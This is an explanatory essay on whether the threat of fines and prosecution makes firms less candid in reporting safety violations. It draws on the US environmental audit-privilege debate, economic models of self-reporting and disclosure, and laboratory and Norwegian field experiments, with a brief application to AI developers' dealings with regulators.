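# Does the Threat of Enforcement Make Firms Less Candid About Safety?

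## The question and how it can be measured

Regulators of hazardous industries get much of their information from the firms they regulate. An inspector may visit a factory once in several years, while the people who run it are there every day. Most of these regulators can also fine a firm, order it to change its practices or refer it to a prosecutor. Industry has long complained that firms tell their regulators less when they fear punishment. This complaint appears in environmental protection, workplace safety, aviation and medicine, and more recently in artificial intelligence.

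The claim is that firms disclose safety problems less candidly when their enforcement exposure is greater. Candid disclosure means telling an authority about hazards, failures or violations promptly, completely and accurately. Enforcement exposure is the risk that what a firm tells an authority leads to a fine, order or prosecution against it. Whether punishment is worthwhile is a separate question, because a fine could make a firm less candid and also make its plant safer.

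### The dispute over environmental audits

In the United States, the claim led to a wave of legislation in the 1990s. Many manufacturers had begun to run self-audits, searches of their own operations for violations, which the law generally did not require. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how firms called for protection after facing significant fines for problems that their audits had found and that regulators might never have detected. The Coors case in Colorado is the well-known example.

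State legislatures gave firms that audit themselves two kinds of legal protection. An audit privilege keeps self-audit documents out of legal proceedings or public view. Immunity prevents the regulator from punishing a violation the firm discloses. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993, Colorado combined a privilege with immunity in 1994, and by October 1997 about 24 states had enacted one or both.

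The Senate discussed the question that month at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Environmental Audits* (1998). Senator Michael Enzi of Wyoming complained that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use a self-audit as "a road map for prosecution". Even where a state had promised immunity, the EPA could bring its own case on top of the state's, a practice known as over-filing. Grayson and Riewer (1997), lawyers in private practice who favoured the state laws, used the same image in *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws*. Enzi said that 2 percent of regulated businesses were on any inspection schedule, and argued that a small firm that audited itself therefore took on a risk it could otherwise reasonably hope to escape.

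Paul Wallach, a lawyer who testified for the National Association of Manufacturers, said companies still audited, but more narrowly. Some kept specific findings out of writing, he said, and employees were less candid with the auditors. According to a comment submitted to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1994), even treating convicted firms leniently for having a good compliance programme would discourage self-auditing, because prosecutors would probably demand the firm's privileged documents as proof that the programme existed.

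In *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), the EPA waived the punitive part of a civil penalty for firms that found, reported and fixed their own violations on its conditions, but it opposed both blanket immunity and audit privilege, which would let firms keep their audits secret. It argued that a privilege would let defendants claim almost any damaging evidence as "audit" material, and that eighteen months of public consultation had produced no evidence that firms needed one. It could also cite a 1995 survey of American companies by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. More than 90 percent of the companies that conducted audits said that one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did, which suggests that the threat of enforcement makes firms look harder for violations.

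Neither side had measured candour. When a senator asked for a case in which a company had relied on the EPA's policy and then suffered for it, Wallach replied that such cases existed but were hard to provide because they were still pending. Enzi said that firms in most of the states with audit laws had cut back their searches for fear of the EPA, but gave no figures. The survey answer that the EPA quoted concerns why firms search for violations, not whether they disclose them. Stoner and Miller (1999), both on the EPA's staff, report a survey of 988 manufacturing facilities in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. More than three-quarters of the facilities carried out audits. Fewer than a third of the facilities that audited had ever told a regulator about a violation that an audit uncovered, though some of the rest may have had nothing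 to disclose. Both sides could still have been right, because a firm may search its plant thoroughly in case inspectors come and keep the results to itself in case they fine it.

### Four distinctions

Punishment can fall on a company or on a person, and the two may have opposite interests. The EPA's waiver covered the company, but the agency could still recommend prosecuting individual managers and employees. Wallach objected that the people who gave the auditors information got no protection. A company can therefore have good reason to report a falsified log while the supervisor who falsified it has strong reason to keep quiet. Research on how individuals behave under threat is more relevant to the supervisor than to the board.

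It also matters whether the law requires the report. Disclosure is voluntary if no law requires it at the time the firm makes it. Reporting is mandatory if the law does require it, though the firm can still report late, partly or not at all. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm weighs the consequences of disclosing against the chance that the authority will find the violation anyway. When reporting is mandatory, staying silent is a further offence, so tougher enforcement can raise the penalties for silence as well as for the violations that firms report. Its net effect could therefore be to increase or reduce reporting.

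A tally of "voluntary disclosures" under the EPA's policy mixes disclosures that the law required with disclosures that it did not, because the policy's test was whether the firm had *discovered* the violation voluntarily. A violation found by a legally required emissions monitor did not qualify, but one that the firm had a legal duty to report could, if the firm had found it through its own efforts.

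Firms may also fear things other than a regulator's fine. In a written statement to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, Senator Trent Lott called audit documents a roadmap "for third parties to sue". Wallach mentioned citizen suits and mass claims for toxic injury, and Enzi spoke of small-business owners who dreaded what their neighbours would think. Waiving the fine removes none of these fears. Firms that stay silent after a waiver may be afraid of private lawsuits or press coverage, so a researcher who attributes their silence to fear of the regulator may be wrong.

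Comparing state laws could in principle separate fear of the fine from fear of the documents reaching other people, but federal enforcement complicates the comparison. According to Grayson and Riewer, Oregon protected the audit report from disclosure but gave no immunity from penalties, South Dakota gave a presumption against penalties but no privilege, and Colorado gave both. The EPA could still pursue violations, whatever the state law promised. Five Texas companies that had disclosed violations under their state's law received EPA letters of inquiry about those same violations, so a state's promise of immunity protected companies less than its text suggested.

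Finally, a firm can send many reports without being candid. According to Grayson and Riewer, many of the early disclosures to the EPA concerned reporting and paperwork errors. This was probably in part because the EPA's terms excluded violations that had caused serious harm. Grayson and Riewer objected that these violations most need investigation and prompt disclosure. An authority that rewards firms for reporting minor violations will receive reports of minor violations, so a high total doesn't show that firms are candid about serious ones.

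Reports can also be wrong without being dishonest. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a confidential system through which pilots and other aviation workers report incidents. It notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. Counting reports does not show whether they are complete or accurate, so researchers need to compare them with some other record.

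### Why a count of reports misleads

Most authorities publish how many reports they receive. That number is a product of two others:

reports = events × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of reportable events that someone reports. If a chemical plant has 100 reportable leaks in a year and reports 10 percent of them, the regulator receives 10 reports. If the plant has 80 leaks the next year and reports half of them, the regulator receives 40. Reports have quadrupled, although leaks have fallen by a fifth. An official who sees only the reports can't distinguish this from a rise in leaks from 100 to 400 with the reporting rate unchanged at 10 percent.

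This problem is worse for the claim about enforcement, because punishment may change both the number of events and the share that firms report. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports a year from a firm that reports half of its 100 events. The regulator doubles its fines, and reports fall to 30. If the fines worked as intended, events fell to 60 and the firm still reported half of them. If the fines made the firm less candid, there were still 100 events but the firm reported only 30 percent of them. The regulator can't tell which happened from the number of reports alone. A rise in reports after a grant of immunity is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that firms became more open or more careless.

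The reporting rate also combines two steps, because a firm has to find an event before it can report it. A firm that finds 80 percent of its violations and reports a quarter of those has a reporting rate of 20 percent, and so does a firm that finds a quarter and reports 80 percent of those. Fear of punishment could produce either pattern, even though the first firm is hiding most of what it knows, while the second hardly looks but is fairly honest about the little it finds.

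Counts of audits and disclosures are limited evidence of how candid firms are. Texas's environmental agency told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that it had received about 650 notices from organisations planning a self-audit, and that about 100 of the audits had led to disclosures, covering 430 violations. The agency presented this as a success, and many of the violations were of a kind that a routine inspection would have missed. But the figures don't show what happened in the other 550 or so planned audits. Those organisations may have found no violations, not yet finished, or fixed violations without reporting them. The state's privilege protected an audit report whether or not the firm disclosed its contents.

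The FAA acknowledges this limit in its own system. People report only some of the events they could, and whether they file a report depends partly on whether they have heard of the system and how serious they think the incident was. The agency advises against using the reports to determine trends and recommends using them to spot hazards that deserve a closer look.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

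To measure candour, researchers need to learn the number of events from someone other than the reporter. In a laboratory, the experimenter creates the events and so knows the exact reporting rate. The experimenter can also change the penalty while holding everything else constant, which gives strong evidence about cause. But the subjects are usually individuals playing for small sums, and a company with a legal department may act differently. A randomised field trial has real stakes, but regulators seldom choose at random which firms face punishment. Before any measurement, a formal model can show under what conditions a calculating firm would report itself, but not how many firms calculate that way or how large the effect is.

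Record audits take injuries from a source the employer does not control, such as workers' medical records, and check whether the employer reported them to the authority. This gives an estimate of the reporting rate, the quantity that matters most here. However, a low rate has many possible causes. The employer may not know the rule, or may honestly disagree about whether an injury counts. Record audits are therefore evidence about the effect of enforcement only when researchers can show that the reporting rate changes with exposure to enforcement.

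Changes in the law and data on companies under heavier or lighter inspection have the advantage of involving real firms and real fines, but the counting problem is also most severe there. A new immunity rule tends to come with publicity and simpler forms, either of which could raise the number of reports on its own. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so heavily inspected firms differ from the others before any inspector arrives.

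Surveys and investigated cases give the most direct evidence of motive. An investigation can uncover internal documents that show what a company knew and when it decided to say nothing. But investigators look into firms they already suspect, so these cases don't show how common such conduct is. Survey answers may be biased, because a manager asked whether fines discourage auditing can guess which answer might lead to lower fines.

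Much of the evidence on reporting concerns pilots, nurses and other individuals, and it does not automatically apply to companies. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude generally knows it and only has to decide whether to report it, while a company has to decide whether to look for problems, what to write down and which lawyer should see it. NASA, which runs the aviation reporting system, keeps a pilot's name from the FAA, but a firm that reports a violation at a particular plant can hardly stay anonymous if the regulator is to check the repair. The stakes differ too, since a pilot may lose a licence and a nurse may fear a superior more than any regulator, while a company can weigh a fine against the cost of compliance and treat both as expenses. Firms may respond to penalties more than individuals do because they make this calculation, or less because they deal with the same regulator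 for decades and have employees who may talk anyway. The evidence about individuals still has some bearing on firms, though it is uncertain how much, because a company's disclosure also begins with an employee telling a colleague what went wrong.

The same question now arises for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many tasks, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from them under threat of a fine. The UK AI Security Institute tests such models but cannot punish their developers. If developers are more open with the Institute than with the AI Office, fear of enforcement is one possible reason. They may also be guarding trade secrets, bargaining over the rules, or worrying that sensitive details will leak. Outsiders trying to choose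 among these explanations have little information beyond the number of incidents reported, because often only the developer knows how many there were to report.

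## When a company gains by reporting itself: the theory

A firm that finds a violation in its own plant can report it and pay a known penalty, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and later work often starts from their model. The economist Arun Malik independently published a similar analysis of pollution control in 1993. In these models, the threat of punishment makes firms report, provided that the penalty for firms that come forward is low enough.

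### A known penalty or a gamble

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, each party decides whether to commit a harmful act that benefits it. The authority examines a random share p of the parties, and an examination always reveals the act. A party pays the full penalty s if an examination exposes it, and a reduced penalty r if it reports first. It is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average cost, so it reports if

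r ≤ ps

If the chance of an examination is 20 percent and the full penalty is 100, a party that stays silent faces an average penalty of 20. It reports if reporting costs 20 or less.

Leniency doesn't encourage violations if the authority sets the reduced penalty at exactly 20, because a violator then pays 20 on average whether or not it has the option of reporting. The authority also has less work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 firms are in violation. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 200 firms and finds about 20 of the violations. With self-reporting, all 100 violators report, and the authority examines 20 percent of the other 900 firms. It learns of all 100 violations and makes only 180 examinations.

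Self-reporting may bring further savings. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) reports Malik's argument that a firm is probably cheaper to punish if it has admitted a violation, because the authority needs less evidence and the firm is less likely to fight the penalty. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) notes that firms that don't report themselves clean up only when the authority catches them.

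The discount that makes reporting worthwhile is 1 − p, so it has to be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to criminal suspects, who should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police have nearly solved the case. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes an extreme case, in which Coors reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then used the company's own disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. Because the probability of detection was close to zero, disclosure would have been worthwhile only if the state had forgiven nearly all of the fine.

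Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why real firms often stay silent. The discount for reporting may be too small, and they thought it often was. Some firms underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or don't realise that they are breaking a rule. Others know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. This last reason affects which firms come forward. The EPA's policy forgave only 75 percent of the punitive part of a penalty if the firm had not found the violation through a systematic audit programme. If the punitive part were the whole penalty, and disclosure had no other disadvantage, the offer would attract only firms that put their chance of detection above 25 percent. The regulator would then hear mostly about violations it had a fair chance of finding anyway.

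The chance of detection is also lower than the chance of an inspection, since inspectors miss some violations. If they visit 40 percent of plants and spot the violation in half of those, p is 20 percent.

A firm with a serious violation might also confess only to a minor one. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell have the authority continue to examine firms that confess to lesser violations. Suppose that the maximum penalty is 200, and that confessing costs 50 for the worst violation and 10 for a minor one. The authority then has to examine 25 percent of the firms that report nothing and about 21 percent of those that report the minor violation. A firm with the worst violation expects to pay 50 whether it confesses fully, confesses partly or says nothing, so it has no reason to lie. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that in practice firms will have a motive to understate their violations, and suggest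 that a firm may disclose only its milder ones because it expects to be inspected less in return. The typical violation disclosed under the EPA's policy was relatively minor, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes*.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also think the savings are smaller than they look. Even if every firm reported itself, the authority would have to keep its inspectors ready, because firms report only while the threat of inspection is credible.

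### Costs that a regulator can't waive

Kaplow and Shavell's condition counts only the authority's own penalties, but the firms in the dispute over environmental audits also feared lawsuits and publicity. A simple extension includes these costs. A firm reports if

(1 − d)F + K < p(F + K)

- F is the fine for a violation that the authority finds itself.
- d is the share of the fine that the authority forgives if the firm reports.
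- p is the detection probability, the chance that the authority finds a violation the firm has not disclosed.
- K is every other cost to the firm of the violation becoming known, such as lawsuits, lost trade secrets and bad publicity.

The left side is what the firm pays if it reports. The right side is the average cost of silence. Rearranging gives the share of the fine that the authority has to forgive:

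d > (1 − p)(1 + K/F)

With a fine of 100, the condition gives these results:

| Detection probability (p) | Other costs (K) | Share of the fine to forgive (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | more than 80% |
| 0.2 | 10 | more than 88% |
| 0.2 | 30 | more than 104%, which is impossible |
| 0.4 | 30 | more than 78% |

In the third row, even full immunity doesn't make reporting worthwhile. A firm that reports pays no fine but still bears the other costs of 30, while a firm that stays silent has a 20 percent chance of paying 130, for an expected cost of 26. At this detection probability, full immunity stops working once the other costs reach 25. In the fourth row, the other costs are the same but the detection probability is doubled, and a partial discount is enough. A regulator that can't protect firms from lawsuits may therefore get more disclosure by inspecting more often than by reducing fines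 further.

Removing the fine for every firm, rather than only for those that report, produces no disclosure in this model unless firms gain something by telling. If F is zero for everyone, the condition becomes K < pK, which can't hold if K is positive and detection is less than certain. Reporting would make the firm certain to bear the other costs, which it might escape by keeping quiet.

That gain, G, reduces the cost of reporting. With no fine, the firm reports if G > (1 − p)K. At a detection probability of 0.2 and other costs of 30, the gain has to exceed 24. It could be technical help with a fault, a reputation for honesty, or gentler treatment later. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* reports that regulators moved enforcement resources away from firms that had disclosed voluntarily. Stafford models this reward in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* and finds that it increases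 auditing and the disclosure of inadvertent violations. Under reasonable conditions, though, disclosure can also replace deliberate compliance, so a firm might earn leniency by reporting accidental violations while breaking other rules on purpose.

In the model, the industry complaint can be right when a firm gains by reporting. For example, a firm with a gain of 15, other costs of 10 and a detection probability of 0.2 reports if there is no fine, because reporting leaves it 5 ahead while silence costs it 2 on average. If the authority imposes a fine of 100 and forgives half of it for firms that report, reporting costs the firm 45 and silence costs it 22 on average, so it stays silent. If the authority forgives 90 percent instead, reporting costs only 5 and the firm reports again.

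Even in this simple model, a larger fine can make firms more or less candid. It discourages reporting if the discount is below 1 − p and encourages it if the discount is above. For example, with other costs of 30, no gain and a 95 percent discount, a firm facing a detection probability p of 0.2 stays silent at a fine of 100 but reports if the fine exceeds 200.

This extension uses invented numbers for illustration. It assumes that the firm knows about the violation, acts as a single decision-maker, is risk-neutral, estimates p correctly and faces the decision only once. It also assumes that the other costs are the same whether the firm confesses or the authority catches it, which is doubtful, since a cover-up may look worse than the violation. If exposure would cost the firm 60 in lawsuits and publicity and confession only 30, full immunity again makes confession the less expensive choice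 at a detection probability of 0.2, because silence now has an expected cost of 32. A firm that dislikes risk would also accept a smaller discount, because reporting replaces an uncertain cost with a known one.

The condition leaves out any separate penalty for silence, so it describes voluntary disclosure better than mandatory reporting. Kaplow and Shavell cite the American law on hazardous waste, under which failing to report a release can bring fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. In the third row of the table, an extra penalty of just over 20 for concealment would be enough for a company to gain by reporting under immunity. If the authority forgave nothing, the extra penalty would have to exceed 520, more than five times the original fine. A legal duty to report therefore removes the need for leniency only if the penalty for concealment is very large or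 detection is likely.

Lower fines may even improve compliance where the law requires firms to report on themselves. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, find this "under plausible conditions" in a model of pollution standards. For example, a lower fine could lead more firms to admit that they are over the limit, and the regulator can then order them to stop.

### Firms that avoid finding out

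All of this assumes that the firm already knows what it has done wrong. In a large plant it may not know unless it searches, and if it doesn't search, it has nothing to report or hide. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four facilities in Texas.

Pfaff and Sanchirico model a firm that first chooses whether to pay for an investigation and then, if it finds a problem, whether to fix it. Their central assumption is that an investigation makes the regulator more likely to discover any violation the firm leaves unfixed, because the search creates documents and makes employees aware of the problem.

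Suppose a plant is causing harm worth 30 and the fine is 100. The regulator's chance of finding the violation is 15 percent if the firm hasn't investigated and 30 percent if it has. An investigation costs 2 and the repair costs 20. Once the firm knows about the problem, it will repair it, because 20 is less than the expected fine of 30. But investigating and repairing together cost 22, while the expected fine is only 15 if the firm never investigates. So the firm doesn't investigate, and society suffers harm of 30 that the firm could have prevented for 22.

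The firm has even less incentive to investigate if the repair is too expensive to be worthwhile, because investigating then gains it nothing and doubles its expected fine. Punishment well designed for firms that know about their violations can therefore discourage other firms from looking for theirs.

A self-audit also lowers the discount a firm needs before it gains by reporting itself. In this example, the audit raises the probability of detection from 15 to 30 percent, so with no other costs, the discount must exceed 70 percent rather than 85 percent. The higher probability of detection makes disclosure more attractive after an audit, but it also makes the firm reluctant to carry one out.

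Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to impose heavier fines on firms that haven't investigated themselves than on firms that have. Regulators usually can't see which firms have investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose treating disclosure as a sign of it. In the example, the fine would be 30 for a violation the firm discloses and 200 for one the regulator finds. A firm that doesn't investigate would then pay 30 on average, so it prefers to spend 22 on finding and fixing the problem. A firm that investigated but didn't fix the problem would also rather disclose it and pay 30 than stay silent and expect to pay 60. However, this works only if the regulator can verify that a disclosure is true and complete.

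Another of their proposals is for the regulator to impose a smaller fine when an internal document reveals the violation, because such a document suggests that the firm had been looking for violations. In their numerical example, a document reveals 70 percent of detected violations if the firm investigated, but only 20 percent if it didn't. They set the fine at eight times the harm without a document and one-third of the harm with one. The second figure appears to be a slip, since their equations balance only at one and a third times the harm. Under this proposal, a firm's own paperwork would reduce its fine, which is the opposite of what Coors experienced.

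Investigations also cost money. Murphy and Stranlund describe a later result by Innes: if firms have to pay to learn whether they comply, a discount large enough to make them search and report also weakens their incentive to prevent violations. Suppose an audit costs 1, one audit in ten finds a violation, and an unreported violation costs the firm 20 on average. A firm that doesn't audit expects to pay 2. An audit breaks even only if the penalty for a disclosed violation falls to 10, which gives the firm less reason to avoid violations. Murphy and Stranlund also found this trade-off in a laboratory experiment.

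Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considers a company that is liable for its employees' crimes. Internal policing deters some employees, but it also produces evidence against those who offend anyway. Suppose a company without internal policing has 10 offences a year, and the authorities detect 10 percent of them. At a fine of 100 per offence, it expects to pay 100 a year. If internal policing reduces the offences to 6 but raises detection to 30 percent, the company expects to pay 180. Doubling the fine makes policing even less attractive, because policing would then raise the expected fines from 200 to 360.

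Making a company liable for its staff doesn't always create this problem. The effect depends on whether policing prevents offences faster than it exposes them. If policing had cut the offences to 3, it would have reduced the bill to 90. In a law review article on corporate crime, Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on the whole entity might discourage monitoring within professional firms, while civil fines might improve deterrence under some conditions. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) compare strict liability for employees' wrongdoing with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports the wrongdoing. Such rules give credit for policing, but prosecutors then have to judge whether the programme was genuine.

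Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the company as one actor that lacks knowledge of itself, while Arlen and Kraakman focus on the conflict between a company and its employees. The same firm may have both problems. Its board may decline to commission an audit, and a supervisor may make sure that any audit that does happen finds nothing.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

The models so far assume that the authority learns nothing from a firm's silence. But the authority might reasonably ask why the firm is silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in the same year, analysed sellers who can prove their product's quality but don't have to. In their models, buyers assume that anything a seller withholds is unfavourable.

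Suppose firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its score and can prove it. If no firm discloses, outsiders assume that each one scores 50, the average. Firms above 50 then gain by disclosing. Once they do, outsiders know that the silent firms score below 50 and assume an average of 25, so firms between 25 and 50 disclose as well. This continues until every firm except the worst has a reason to disclose. Firms reveal moderately bad news, even without the threat of a fine, because silence would make outsiders suspect something worse.

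This happens only if disclosure costs nothing, outsiders know that the firm has the information, and they can check what it tells them. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia replaced the first assumption with a cost of disclosure, which could arise, for example, because competitors learn something useful. As Richardson explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), firms then disclose only news that is better than some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost.

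In the safety-score example, if each point is worth one unit of money to the firm and disclosure costs 10 units, firms scoring below 20 stay silent. If disclosure costs 30, firms scoring below 60 stay silent, including some that are safer than average. At a cost of 50 or more, no firm discloses. Outsiders can no longer assume that a silent firm has the worst score, because a silent firm with a decent record looks the same as a dangerous one.

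Companies can also delay disclosure rather than withhold information for good. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu notes that the commercial cost of revealing information may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure and could help explain why some companies report their accounts late. Companies with the most private information may also have the most to lose by revealing it. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) model private information and the cost of revealing it as rising together, whereas earlier models treated them as independent.

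The self-audit problem weakens the inference from silence in a different way. If outsiders don't know whether a firm has investigated, its silence may mean only that it has no results. A firm that has found something bad can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never looked. A regulator that wants to draw conclusions from silence may have to require the investigation first.

### Predictions that separate these explanations

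If firms conceal known violations because they fear the fine, they should report more when the regulator forgives a larger share of the fine for self-reporting, and when inspections become more frequent. Firms whose violations are easiest to detect should respond first. A higher fine should reduce reporting where the discount for self-reporting is small and could increase it where the discount is large. These effects could cancel out in a study that finds no effect of fines on average.

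If lawsuits and publicity are the main obstacle to self-reporting, keeping disclosures confidential should encourage it more than forgiving the fine, which should have little effect. Oregon's audit privilege should then have produced more disclosure than South Dakota's presumption against penalties. Firms should also be reluctant to talk to a body that can't fine them, unless it protects confidentiality better or offers them something in return.

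If firms deliberately avoid learning about violations, they should conduct fewer and shallower audits and write less down, and an investigator who later read their files would find few records of violations. If firms instead conceal what they find, the investigator would find violations that they had recorded but never reported. Protecting audits from punishment should lead firms that had avoided looking to search more, but it might only lead firms that had concealed violations to report more of them.

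Unlike all of these, commercial secrecy can give a firm a reason to withhold good news. A firm that fears only punishment has little reason to withhold the result of a test that its product passed, but one that is guarding its methods may withhold that result along with the failures, and release both once competitors can no longer learn much from them.

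## Laboratory and randomised field experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can test the theory directly, because they can set both what participants lose by disclosing a violation and what they lose by staying silent. The experiments on real firms in Norway, India and California randomised inspections, audits and auditors' pay, but did not randomise the penalty for a violation that a firm discloses.

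### A lower fine for disclosure

Murphy and Stranlund gave 180 students at the University of Massachusetts a simple business decision. Each student chose the probability of an accident, between 5 and 95 percent, and earned more by choosing a higher one. An accident itself cost the student nothing, but the experimenters audited each student with a probability of 60 percent and imposed a $2.50 fine if the audit found an accident, so keeping quiet about one cost $1.50 on average.

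Every student made this decision under seven sets of rules. Under the first, they could not disclose an accident. Under the other six, they could commit to disclosing any accident in return for a lower fine. In three of those six, students learned for free whether they had had an accident. In the other three, they had to pay 20 cents to find out, much as a firm has to pay for a self-audit.

| Fine for a disclosed accident | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Share of accidents disclosed |
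|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure not possible | none | n/a | 92 | n/a |
| $2.35 | none | 38 | 83 | 22% |
| $1.50 | none | 79 | 91 | 47% |
| $0.97 | none | 117 | 112 | 72% |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 42% |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 61% |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 81% |

The expected accidents are the students' estimated accident probabilities added together. The last column divides the disclosers' expected accidents by the total.

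When students knew for free whether they had had an accident, cutting the fine for disclosure from $2.35 to $0.97 tripled the number who disclosed. This supports one part of the industry complaint, that people disclose less when the authority punishes what they disclose. But the fine for an undisclosed accident was always $2.50 and the chance of an audit was always 60 percent, so the experiment can't show how students would have reacted to tougher enforcement overall.

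The students responded more gradually than the theory predicts. At a fine of $2.35, 38 students disclosed even though silence was cheaper on average. At $0.97, disclosure saved an average of 53 cents, but 63 students stayed silent. Economists usually assume that everyone discloses when the two options cost the same on average, as they did at $1.50, but fewer than half of the students did. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that some students liked to gamble and others disliked it, but they did not measure this. If firms vary as much as the students did, only some will disclose when a regulator sets its discount exactly at the theoretical threshold.

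A lower fine for disclosure also made the students less careful. With a $1.50 fine and free information, expected accidents were almost the same as when disclosure was impossible (p = 0.89), as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. With a $0.97 fine, expected accidents rose to 112, 22 percent more than without disclosure. Students who had committed to disclosing chose an accident probability of 69 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for the others.

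Without disclosure, the authority would have missed about 37 of the 92 expected accidents. With a $0.97 fine for disclosure, it would have missed only about 13 of 112, and expected audits fell from 108 to 61. Because candour improved, a regulator that judged the policy by its reporting rate would have thought it a success, even though safety got worse.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends partly on what happens after disclosure. A real regulator can order a firm to stop a leak that might otherwise continue for years, which is the main benefit of self-reporting in Innes's model. In the experiment, disclosing an accident did not lead to any repairs, so the results measure a drawback of leniency but leave out one of the main reasons for it.

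Charging students 20 cents to find out about an accident also reduced disclosure. When the fine was $0.97, the charge reduced the number of students who disclosed from 117 to 94. A risk-neutral student should have been indifferent between paying to find out and not paying at that fine. Expected accidents were higher than without disclosure, as Innes had predicted, and the difference was 7 percent (p = 0.05).

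Murphy and Stranlund rotated the order of the six sets of rules that allowed disclosure, but every student played without disclosure first. Comparisons with that first stage are therefore less reliable than comparisons among the six, because the differences could partly reflect practice. Practice may be why expected accidents were lowest, at 83, when the discount for disclosure was almost worthless. Murphy and Stranlund suggest instead that merely being offered the option to disclose made students who declined it slightly more careful.

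It is harder to say how far the results apply to companies. The students knew they had a 60 percent chance of being audited, while a firm has to guess its chance, which may be far lower. If only 2 percent of firms can expect an inspection, as Senator Enzi told the Senate, the discount has to exceed 98 percent even if inspectors never miss anything. The students also had no lawsuits or bad publicity to fear, and the instructions mentioned only an unspecified accident, so disclosing it did not mean admitting to pollution. They had to decide whether to disclose before they knew if an accident had happened, whereas a manager usually decides after finding the leak, when saying nothing may be more tempting.

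Students could also decline to disclose without breaking any rule. *Designing self-reporting regimes to encourage truth telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2013) compared voluntary with compulsory reporting in another laboratory experiment, which involved a production task and accidents. Many participants were dishonest under both regimes, but they reported accidents more often when reporting was compulsory. Friesen and Gangadharan conclude that people's dislike of lying outweighed any tendency for a legal duty to weaken their own wish to be honest. If employees feel the same way, a legal duty to report may increase candour even where the penalty for concealment is too small to make reporting cheaper. However, a company's answer may pass through several people, and perhaps none of them will feel that they have lied.

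### Norwegian importers reporting on themselves

In 2007 the Norwegian environmental protection agency began to enforce rules it had largely neglected on hazardous substances in manufactured goods. It had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and construction products from Asia. It knew little about how well they complied, so it chose at random which ones to audit. Officials shuffled the list in a spreadsheet and worked down from the top, taking more firms from the groups they thought likely to do more harm. Telle, who helped the agency set up the experiment, analysed 534 audits from its first three rounds in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (2012). The firms didn't know they were part of an experiment.

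Some firms received a visit from an official, who filled in a form about their products, their knowledge of the rules and their handling of waste. Others had to fill in the same form themselves and post it to the agency. An official then read each form and decided whether it showed a violation. Because firms were randomly assigned to one type of audit or the other, both groups should have had about the same share of violators.

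Officials found at least one violation in 54 percent of the on-site audits but only 30 percent of the self-audits. The difference of 24 percentage points has a standard error of 5, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 34 points. By these figures, the self-audits found violations in 44 percent fewer firms than the on-site audits. Telle writes 80 percent fewer, but the on-site audits found violations in 80 percent more firms than the self-audits. If inspectors had caught every violator, the self-audits would have revealed about 56 percent of them. Inspectors probably missed some, so the true share is probably lower.

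This is unusually good evidence that firms under-report, because it comes from real companies with a legal duty to answer. Why they did so is less certain. Telle calls the reporting evasive but acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules, perhaps because they had chosen not to learn them. The two kinds of audit may also have uncovered different kinds of violation, and the agency didn't record how serious the violations were.

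Fear of a fine is not the obvious explanation either, because the agency normally responded to a violation with a warning letter that gave the firm a deadline to prove that it now complied. It reserved formal sanctions for firms that didn't respond adequately, and rarely referred cases for prosecution, for instance when a firm had falsified records. For most firms, honesty would have led to an order to fix the problem, which could mean giving up a profitable product. Waiving fines would have done little for these firms, because they could already expect to avoid one by complying once caught. Telle points out that such a system gives firms a reason to remain ignorant of the rules and to cooperate only after the agency has detected a violation.

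Before the first audits, the agency also sent a randomly chosen group of firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. Later audits found violations at 41 percent of these firms and 33 percent of firms that got no letter. After Telle adjusted for how the agency drew its sample, the difference shrank to 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 6. The letter may therefore have reduced violations by as much as 10 points or increased them by as much as 14. Firms may not have read or believed it, or they may have expected a warning before any punishment.

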